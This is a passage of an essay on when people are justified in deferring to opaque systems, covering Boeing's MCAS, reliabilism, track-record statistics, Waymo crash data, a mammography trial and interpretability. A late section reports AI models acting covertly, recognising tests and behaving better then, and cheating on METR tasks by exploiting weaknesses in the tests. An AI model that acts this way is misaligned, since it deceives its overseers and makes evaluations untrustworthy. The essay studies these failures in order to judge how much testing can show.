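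Boeing had followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. On the earlier flight, which landed safely, the captain disconnected the motor 2 minutes and 22 seconds after he had reported an instrument failure to the controller. The FAA studied that flight after the first crash and concluded that an average crew who didn't already know about the problem could work out what was happening. But a third pilot in the cockpit had warned that crew that the aircraft was diving, and the captain knew that an engineer had just replaced the sensor.

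In November 2018 the FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which gave them an approved way to override MCAS. Four months later, according to preliminary findings summarised by KNKT, the Ethiopian crew carried out the runaway stabilizer checklist and used the cut-out switches, but then could not adjust the stabilizer by hand, and the plane crashed.

The objection is therefore a strong argument against relying on a crew to diagnose a false premise in an emergency. At Warsaw the crew would have had nine seconds to make the diagnosis, and they had no override. Designers can instead make the machine test the premise, as they did by requiring a second pressure transmitter to confirm the first one's reading before a reactor's relief valve opens. After the 737 MAX accidents, the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how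 quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure.

The 5.5-degree comparison is an override of this kind, worked out in advance. It would have blocked MCAS on both accident flights, where the sensors differed by about 21 and 59 degrees. But it tests only whether the two sensors agree, so if both read too high by the same amount, MCAS would still act on the error.

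## Must a person understand a system to be justified in deferring to it?

Nobody can correct a large neural network premise by premise, as engineers corrected MCAS. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes it wrong to rely on one. Some think people need access to the facts and steps an output depends on. Others think it is enough for the system to be reliable.

### The case for access

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as *epistemically opaque* to a person who does not know all the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if no human could know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, most of which run through too many steps, too fast, for any person or group to follow.

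Opacity comes in degrees, as San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. A person can understand a two-of-four vote in a few minutes. The 100,000 lines of code at Sizewell B were too much for one reader, but a team could divide them up. A large trained network is opaque even to the people who trained it.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two obstacles to checking a computer's work. The computer may discard its intermediate steps before anyone sees them, or it may keep them all but produce too many to check. A network with 100 billion parameters typically needs about 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one word fragment, which would take a person over 6,000 years at one a second. People who already know how an adding circuit works can treat it as a single step, and interpretability researchers are looking for parts of networks that people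 could treat the same way.

Access to a system's reasoning matters because its record on past cases may not show how it will handle a new one. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that predicted the risk pneumonia posed to each patient. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to send home would have turned away people who badly needed treatment, and the network's accuracy on past patients would not have revealed the problem. A doctor who could see that asthma lowered the risk rating would have had a reason to ask why.

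Justified deference can't require every user to understand the system, though. Reactor operators are justified in obeying the pressure trip even though they have rarely traced its relay circuits themselves. A more plausible requirement is that somebody has followed the grounds for the system's decisions and that the user has good reason to rely on that person. Unlike the pressure trip, a large neural network doesn't meet this requirement.

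### The case for reliability

Durán and Formanek reject even this weaker requirement. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a reliable espresso machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, but a lucky good cup from a bad machine is no reason to expect another. Durán and Formanek apply the theory to computer simulations under the name *computational reliabilism*, which holds that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, whether or not anyone can follow it.

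On Goldman's theory, people need not know that a process is reliable, so someone who picked a good program by luck could be justified in believing its output. Durán and Formanek ask for more. Researchers who cite a test as evidence of reliability must be able to give reasons for trusting the test. They list four sources of evidence:

- **Verification and validation.** Researchers check that the program correctly implements the mathematical model, and that its results match measurements of the real world.
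- **Robustness.** Researchers check whether different models give the same result. Two differently built simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although they differed by 5% to 10% on how much of the population it would affect.
- **Past successes and failures** of the techniques that went into the program.
- **Expert knowledge**, which they consider weak on its own.

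A person can gather this evidence without following the whole computation, but each source of evidence needs its own support. For example, validation data are no use if the instruments that produced them were faulty. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of support ends.

Durán later extended the theory to machine learning. He defines reliability as what a system would usually do over a suitable range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet, so a track record is only evidence of reliability. He groups the evidence into technical performance, use of established science and expert knowledge, and scrutiny by other people.

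Durán explains why good performance isn't enough, using the example of a network that computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used over 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that this result still gave nobody a reason to believe that a particular person was a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted theory connects these with facial features such as the curve of the mouth.

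Durán uses this case against transparency, since Wu and Zhang could have pointed to the features behind each classification and still had no justification for it. But the case also supports transparency, because someone who learns that a network classifies people as criminals by their mouths and eyes has an excellent reason to reject its output. People also need to know something about how a system works to find out whether it uses established science. Durán's version of reliabilism therefore requires some of the access that it was meant to replace.

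He does allow for systems that only find patterns in data, if other people test the outputs against what they already know. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used an AI system called BenevolentAI to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment. Other scientists warned that it could harm patients with weak immune systems. The researchers largely accepted this limit, and later laboratory tests supported their original claim. People could check the answer before relying on it widely, so they did not need to accept it on trust.

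Doctors use many treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for over half a century without being sure why it works. Relying on plausible explanations has sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials refuted the theory. Defenders of opaque medical AI conclude that doctors should judge a program mainly by careful tests of its accuracy. If doctors choose a less accurate program because they can explain it, some patients will miss a diagnosis that the more accurate one would have given them.

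This argument is strong in fields where people understand the causes poorly. Where they understand them well, as in bridge building, even its defenders think it reasonable to ask for an explanation, and in this respect reactor pressure is more like bridge building than like depression. The comparison with drugs is also weak because a developer can change a network after its trial, whereas patients take the same molecule that the trial tested. Durán also warns that a system may be reliable only in some places. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried IBM's Watson for Oncology, a cancer program with reported success in the United States, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgment.

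Another difficulty is that one system can be both more and less reliable than a doctor, depending on how broadly people define the task, as *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out. Suppose a program is right about 95% of all patients and a doctor about 90%, but among patients under 30 the program is right about 80% and the doctor about 92%. For a patient of 25, the program is the more reliable choice if we go by all patients, but the doctor is if we go by the age group. The narrower group seems more relevant, but it contains fewer past cases, and perhaps nobody has counted them separately.

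### Should a reliable system replace your own judgment?

People who have good evidence that a system is more reliable than they are must still decide what to do with their own opinion. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski defend a *track-record argument* for setting it aside. If an authority is right more often than you are, you will be right most often by adopting its verdicts, and mixing in your own reasons will pull you back towards your own error rate. Philosophers call setting your opinion aside in this way *pre-emption*, because the authority's verdict replaces your reasons.

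For example, a system might answer yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time and a person 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. In 1,000 cases, both would be right 760 times and both would be wrong 10 times. They would disagree in the other 230 cases, and the system would be right in 190 of those.

| What the person does | Right answers in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Always uses their own judgment | 800 |
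| Overrides the system in half the disagreements, picked at random | 875 |
| Always follows the system | 950 |
| Overrides the system only when it is wrong and they are right | 990 |

The person gains by overriding the system only if they are right in more than half of the cases where they do it. In ordinary disagreements they are right 40 times out of 230, or about 17%, so a feeling that the system is wrong is not enough to justify overriding it. But if they have some way of picking out those 40 cases, they would do better to override in them than to always follow the system.

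In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) objects to pre-emption for AI, in which users replace their own reasoning with the system's verdict. A user may wrongly assume that the system has already considered everything the user knows. A human expert out of their depth may hesitate or contradict themselves, but an AI system often gives no such sign. Doctors who defer in this way also get a verdict without the reasoning behind it, and they may lose the skill they would need to notice a mistake.

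Lange proposes a *total-evidence* view instead, on which people weigh the system's output together with their other evidence. He turns this into a rule. People should withhold or reconsider deference if any of four conditions holds, and otherwise defer:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or makes recurring errors.
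- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This rule is closer to pre-emption than its name suggests. A user who has doubts but can't point to one of the four conditions must defer, as Raz and Zagzebski would recommend. The rule resembles the principled ground for overriding MCAS, which requires evidence that a premise is false, except that people could read the premises of MCAS.

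### Applying the four conditions to an opaque system

Users can recognise some cases outside the validated domain without knowing how the system works. If its developers tested it on adult chest X-rays from two makes of scanner, a radiographer can see that a patient is a child or that the scanner is a third make. But the developers may not know which differences affect the network's output. A change in image processing that nobody thought worth recording could affect it more than the make of scanner does. The validated domain is hard even to define for a system that answers questions on any subject.

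People can notice recurring errors only if they find out which outputs were wrong. One doctor may see too few cases to notice a pattern, so a hospital would have to collect results from many doctors. This condition gives almost no protection if nobody can check the outputs, as when operators act on a warning of an explosion and never learn whether one would have happened.

Users can easily notice when authorities disagree, but they also have to judge whether the authorities are comparably reliable, which brings back the problem of the 25-year-old patient. Agreement can also mislead, because two networks trained on the same flawed data may make the same mistake, leaving users no disagreement to notice.

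Users find it hardest to tell whether a system has used their own evidence. A doctor knows that a network that receives only an X-ray has not used what the patient said that morning. But if the network receives the whole medical record, the doctor can't tell whether a particular note affected its output. Lange suggests prompting the system for an updated assessment. The doctor could add the evidence and see whether the answer changes, but a change would not show that the system gave the evidence the right weight.

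Someone who cannot follow a system can therefore apply parts of the rule, but only if other people accurately describe the inputs and the validated domain, and an organisation records errors. Lange accepts that few current systems would easily meet his requirements. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems come close if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and give doctors a way to question odd results.

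### Does it help that someone could have checked?

Being checkable does not make simple logic safer if nobody has checked it, yet much of people's confidence in it comes from the thought that anyone could. If a contact in an untested relay circuit has welded shut, the circuit is just as unsafe whether or not a technician could have found the fault.

People could in principle work out by hand anything a computer works out, but Humphreys dismisses such claims as fantasy when no one could do it in practice. Saying that someone "could have" checked a system should therefore also mean that real people had the time and skill to find the mistake. By that standard, people can check the two-of-four vote, but nobody can check a large network by following its arithmetic.

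Perhaps being able to check a system helps justify deferring to it because other people may have checked it already. If they would have reported a flaw, the absence of reports is some evidence that there is none. Suppose 10% of devices of some kind have a serious flaw, and there is a 50% chance that somebody competent has examined this one and would have announced any flaw. If nobody has announced one, the chance of a flaw falls to about 5%. If the chance of such an examination is only 10%, the chance of a flaw falls only to about 9%. The justification therefore comes from the checks that people have probably made, and it disappears if everyone assumes that someone else has made them.

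*Makers who expect scrutiny* may also take more care. The possibility of a check can then strengthen the justification for deferring to a system even if no check follows, because the makers have already done better work. For this to happen, they must believe that an inspection is likely, that inspectors would recognise a flaw, and that a flaw would have consequences for them. With a neural network, expecting scrutiny can lead makers to choose training data more carefully and report test results more honestly. It has less effect on the parameters, because the makers don't write those themselves and can't read them.

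Finally, people may be able to *trace errors later*, but this does little for the first users. The corrections to MCAS gave later passengers good reason for confidence but came too late for the 346 people who died. Traceability is more useful when early errors are small and people correct them. The signs of reliability listed in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) include practices that let people challenge, audit and correct a system over time. Only corrections that people have already made can count as evidence for a user deciding whether to defer.

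The 2026 essay *No, AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* treats opacity partly as a trade-off between the value of an answer and the effort of following how a system reached it. It argues that highly skilled people must check the answers AI gives at the frontier of research, and that this will get harder as AI solves the easier problems. Machines could do some of the checking, but they would be opaque too, so they would need checking in turn. This is the chain of support that Durán and Formanek could not finish. For the two-of-four vote, the chain can end with a person reading sixteen combinations, but for an opaque system it has to end elsewhere, such as with a proof that people can check or results they can observe.

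### Believing an output and acting on it

Reliabilism is a theory about belief, but deferring to a system is an action, and a person can reasonably believe something and still have good reason not to act on it.

Suppose the system that is right 95% of the time reports that a valve is safe to open. Opening it saves one hour of work if the report is right and causes ten hours of repairs if it is wrong. Opening the valve therefore saves time on average only if the chance that it is safe is above 10 in 11, or about 91%. If a mistake would take 100 hours to repair, the chance has to be above 99%. The 95% record might justify believing the report in both cases, but it justifies opening the valve only when the repairs would take ten hours.

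The choice between pre-emption and total evidence can change what people do. Suppose the person from the earlier example, who is right 80% of the time, thinks the valve is unsafe. Someone who follows pre-emption ignores this opinion, stays 95% confident the valve is safe, and opens it when a mistake would lose ten hours. Someone who weighs all the evidence calculates that the system is right in only 190 of 230 disagreements, or about 83%, and leaves the valve shut. Both think the system is probably right. If the person had agreed with the system, the chance that the valve was safe would have risen to nearly 99%.

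People also sometimes act on outputs they do not believe. They leave a building when the fire alarm sounds, even if they think it is probably a false alarm, because leaving is a minor inconvenience and staying could kill them.

The difference between belief and action also affects how much explanation to demand. A review of the arguments about medical AI, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation. If a doctor makes the decision, the output can be one piece of evidence among several. But this adds protection only if the doctor has other evidence and time to consider it, since a doctor who approves every output is in effect letting the system act alone.

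A system that is reliable at one task may not account for everything that makes an action right. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) gives the example of a weapons system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons to them but takes no account of nearby civilians. A commander may be justified in believing that a vehicle is where the system locates it without being justified in firing at it.

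## How much does a good track record show?

People who cannot follow a system's reasoning can still count how often it has been right. Computational reliabilism treats this track record as evidence, and for a large neural network it is often the best evidence available. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how many cases the record covers.

Suppose a system has a probability p of failing each time people need it, independent of the other times. Its chance of working n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. A system with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of working 100 times in a row, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence against a failure rate of 1%. The chance of it working 300 times in a row is only about 5%.

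Statisticians commonly rule out any failure probability p that would have made a clean run of n demands less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

The simulated emergencies at Sizewell B took about five minutes each. The times below are for testing one system around the clock at that speed.

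| Failure probability to support | Clean demands needed (95%) | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3½ months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 29 years |

Engineers can therefore support modest claims by testing alone. Some time after Sizewell B was licensed, they tested its software on a large set of emergencies representative of real operation. The results supported the required probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10^-3 with high confidence, according to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*.

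A record with one failure is still useful, but the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. With three failures, it rises to about 7.8/n. The limit can mislead if people test many systems and report only the successes. If a company tests 100 systems that each fail on average once in 10,000 demands, about five will get through 30,000 demands without a failure.

### Why testing cannot support very strong claims

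A critical system in an airliner must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours (10^-9 an hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the 3/n rule, supporting the requirement would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut this to about 340 years.

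In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long testers would wait to see one failure. They assumed a system with a 10^-9 chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10^-9 an hour. A single copy would run for over a million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies the average wait would be 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive equipment.

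They also considered whether testers could avoid the wait by finding and fixing bugs, then extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug, on 0.26% after three and on 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough for the ten-hour flight. Finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

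Progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each show up only once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing one of these hardly improves the system, and a program can contain many of them.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly in a test. If a system needs to respond only once a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the same standard in about 16 months. This helps with protection systems, which may go years between real demands, but not with flight controls, which respond to ten or more inputs every second. Testers must also be able to check each output quickly, and checking is often the slow part of the test when the output is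 a medical diagnosis or a long piece of writing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion. If people begin with no opinion about a program's reliability and watch it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running for 1,000 more and about a 9% chance of running for 10,000 more. For a 50% chance of a billion more, people would need to have already seen it run for a billion. If they can test for only 1,000 hours and want a 50% chance of a million more, they must essentially have believed before testing that the program was that reliable.

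The developers' earlier successes could provide some of this confidence, but probably not enough. If a team has used the same method on ten products and all ten were reliable enough, a similar calculation still gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one won't be, and it assumes that the next product is like the others.

Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but doubts about whether the simulation and the marking of the results were correct then mattered more. They also argued that no single numerical limit applies to all software, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

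### Combining a record with prior beliefs

Bayesian methods combine test results with what people already believe. Before the test, an assessor gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and the results then raise some of these probabilities and lower others. But few experts can honestly say how likely they think each rate is. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that if a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion is very sensitive to the probabilities chosen before the test.

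*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less from the expert, who might say only "I am 99% confident that this system fails less than once in 2,000 demands". Many sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

Bishop and colleagues work through this example. Before any testing, the most pessimistic assumption is that the remaining 1% of doubt is a 1% chance that the system always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is then about 1 in 95. After only 50 demands without a failure, it falls to about 1 in 1,750, because a system that fails always or often would probably have failed by then. But it never falls below 1 in 2,000, however long the system runs. The expert never said how likely the failure rate was to be lower than that, so the most pessimistic assumption is that it isn't.

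The figure can improve further if the expert thinks there is some chance that the system has no faults. As a simplified example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is perfect and a 90% chance that it fails once in 1,000 demands. A faulty system would have only a 1% chance of handling 4,600 demands without failing. If the system does so, the chance that it is perfect rises to about 92%, and the chance that it fails on the next demand falls from 9 in 10,000 to less than 1 in 10,000.

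An expert could reasonably give a system some chance of being free of faults if its task is very simple, its design is simple and it has passed some formal verification. The two-of-four vote is a good candidate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) does not allow for that chance with self-driving software. It says that people cannot expect such software to be free of faults, because the software uses imperfect machine learning for a complicated task. Large language models are even less likely to be free of faults.

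*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that high initial confidence can still reduce the testing needed for a driverless car to a feasible amount. But that confidence needs separate support, because using the same tests to establish it and then update it counts those tests twice.

### The assumptions behind the 3/n rule

The 3/n rule applies only if the system and its conditions of use have not changed, people noticed every failure, and the demands are independent. If 30,000 demands consist of 300 groups of nearly identical cases, they may provide little more evidence than 300 separate cases would, and so support an upper limit of about 1 in 100 on the probability of failure per demand.

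*Updates change the system.* A fix can introduce a new fault that is far worse than the old one. Littlewood therefore recommends treating a safety-critical program as new after every fix, and counting only the failure-free running since then. A hospital that checks 1,000 outputs from an AI system every day needs a month of results without a failure to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If the supplier updates the system every month, the hospital has to restart its count each time it reaches that point.

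Littlewood's rule may be too strict for a minor update. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes recent methods that carry some evidence over to a new version if people can assume the change was an improvement. Engineers can sometimes support that assumption by reading the few lines of code that changed, but they cannot do this for a retrained neural network.

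*New conditions can expose old faults.* The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996, reused navigation software that had worked on Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format with a maximum of 32,767. The number had always stayed below that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster. The calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but it kept running. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the conversion failed and the navigation computer shut down. The backup computer, running the same software, had already failed in the same way. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

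More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault, because no Ariane 4 flight produced a number that large. An engineer who read the code and knew the new flight path could have found it.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that future inputs must follow exactly the same pattern as past ones. Some industrial software stops doing its normal job and enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. If that combination never occurred in past use but occasionally occurs in a new plant, the software will occasionally fail there, even though the inputs otherwise match the old record. They also describe software whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

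*Unnoticed failures look like successes.* If people notice only a fraction d of failures, the chance that a demand appears to go well is 1 − dp, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of 3/(dn). If they notice one failure in ten, 30,000 apparently clean demands give an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. If they notice none, the record puts no limit on the failure rate. Usually nobody knows d, because working it out would require finding the failures that people missed.

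Even a noticed failure may be hard to use if the record lacks detail. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that decides whether a driverless car needs to brake. It can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger, and a log might record four failures without their types. They show that an assessor who interprets such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Classifying the failures also takes work, because if the car brakes and nothing happens, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking.

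### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has published crash figures for 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault, and Waymo compares them with the crash rate for human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
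|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The figures imply about 180 crashes with a reported injury and about three with a serious injury or death. Three such crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95% upper limit of about 0.03 per million miles. That limit is about a seventh of the human rate, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

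The evidence is weaker for individual cities. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 67 million miles in Los Angeles, and the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on its crash rate of about 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. It also had none in Atlanta, but it drove only 8.6 million miles there. The limit there is about 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta record alone does not show that Waymo is safer.

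Waymo's advantage also varies with the type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. It had 88 injury crashes in which one vehicle hit another from behind, compared with an expected 169.

People can count these failures because crashes leave damage and injured people, and federal rules require Waymo to report them. The figures for human drivers are less complete because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo adjusts the human rate for crashes with any reported injury to allow for this, but not the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those human rates are probably too low. It also reweights the human rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo does this analysis itself, but it publishes the data, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed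 journals.

The record does not cover everything a driver might face. Analysts have noted that the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo says the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall, but in July 2026 it was preparing to send out driverless cars in Denver, where it snows every winter. It was also starting to test its software in a new model of car. The past miles are still relevant to Denver, but the 3/n rule cannot measure how relevant they are.

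Deaths are too rare for the track record to show much about them. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show that it had a lower rate. Waymo's published comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries.

The record is convincing partly because human drivers set a modest standard. At an average of 20 miles an hour, the upper limit for serious crashes is about 6 in 10 million hours, about 600 times the rate that airliner systems must meet. Waymo uses a separate safety review to decide whether to release each new version of its software, and doesn't claim that beating human drivers makes its cars safe enough.

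### The MASAI trial of mammography

In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

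*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. False alarms did not rise significantly, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

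Finding more cancers is not enough to show that the AI group was better off. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and screening may still have missed dangerous ones. The trial therefore also counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram but before the next one is due. They include cancers the readers missed and fast-growing cancers that were not yet visible.

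*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group, though this difference could have been chance. But the trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was appreciably worse than standard reading, and on this measure it was not. Screening also caught a significantly larger share of cancers in the AI group, and it cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

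Interval cancers let researchers count errors that nobody could see at the time of screening. Women with a growing tumour usually develop symptoms, and doctors then record a diagnosis regardless of the software's score. The researchers had to wait for these diagnoses, and meanwhile the trial's good results did not help the women whose cancers the screening had missed. Random assignment also made the comparison fairer than Waymo's, because both groups came from the same population and went through the same screening programme.

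The results apply to the program together with the radiologists, who still read every mammogram. They don't show what would happen if the program worked alone, or in a country where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. In a Korean screening programme of that kind, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000, a smaller gain than in Sweden. The review that reports both results also includes a figure combining them with a third trial, along with advice not to use it because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

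The results also don't automatically apply to newer software. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a mammography program on past examinations. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figure barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. The update appears to have helped with the cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not with those they missed. Researchers had to test the new version to learn this, but they could do so quickly because they already knew which women had developed cancer.

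### When a system can tell that it is being tested

A relay closes the same way in a proof test as in an emergency, but software can behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and fully controlled the exhaust only during those tests. Engineers had written that software, so someone with access to the code could find the instructions responsible. An AI model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and no line of code would show this.

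Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to follow written principles against covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. Across a range of tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%.

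Some of the apparent thirtyfold improvement in these results may have come from the models recognising tests, so the rate of covert action in real use could be higher than 0.4%. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models acted covertly less often if they treated the situation as a test, and more often if they did not.

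Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Out of 30,000 clean tests, only 3,000 show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test. The upper limit on its failure rate in real use is therefore 1 in 1,000, ten times the figure the testers would calculate from all 30,000. If it recognises every test, the tests show nothing about how it behaves in real use. The testers can get only a rough idea of how many tests it recognised by reading its reasoning, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

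Records from real use avoid part of this problem. Waymo's cars built up their record while carrying passengers, and the women in MASAI were having their ordinary screening. But an AI model that works as an office assistant may rarely meet a situation in which covert action would achieve anything. Thousands of uneventful days would then be weak evidence of what it would do in such a situation.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. METR, which measures what AI models can do, estimates a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated, meaning that it passed by exploiting a weakness in the test instead of doing the task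 as intended.

METR did not consider these figures robust. More tasks would narrow the statistical uncertainty, but they would not remove a 25-fold difference that comes from the scoring. To someone relying on the model's work, an attempt in which it cheated is a failure, but it is counted as one only if somebody notices the cheating. The 3/n rule works only if failures are counted correctly, so it cannot help if a model has learned to make its failures look like successes.

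## Can interpretability do the work of inspection?

Reading a system's logic can settle questions that no number of successes can. Someone who reads the wiring of the two-of-four vote learns every case in which it trips the reactor, and would notice a hidden counter that the tests had missed.

*Interpretability* covers methods for finding out what goes on inside a trained model. To serve as inspection, a method would have to accurately describe what the model does in every case, including those nobody has tried.

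### Models simple enough to read

People can meet this standard by not using opaque models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can read, rather than explain an opaque model afterwards. Such an explanation is a simpler model of the original. If it always agreed with the original, people would not need the original. So it must be wrong in some cases, and the user cannot tell which.

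Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. Some evidence against that belief comes from COMPAS, a program that some American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers found COMPAS did no better on records from Broward County, Florida, than a model with only two inputs, and no better than the pooled guesses of ordinary people. Suppose the two inputs are age, from 18 to 90, and number of previous convictions, from 0 to 40. The model then has 73 × 41 = 2,993 possible cases, which would fit in a grid on one large sheet of paper.

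Defenders of opaque models can make three replies, but none is a reason to choose an opaque model where a readable one is as accurate. The first is that COMPAS is an easy target, because it is opaque partly for being proprietary, and Rudin and her colleagues have criticised that secrecy. The second is that nobody has built a readable model that can hold a conversation or write software as large language models do. The third is that MCAS was dangerous even though engineers could read it in full.

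### Explanations added afterwards

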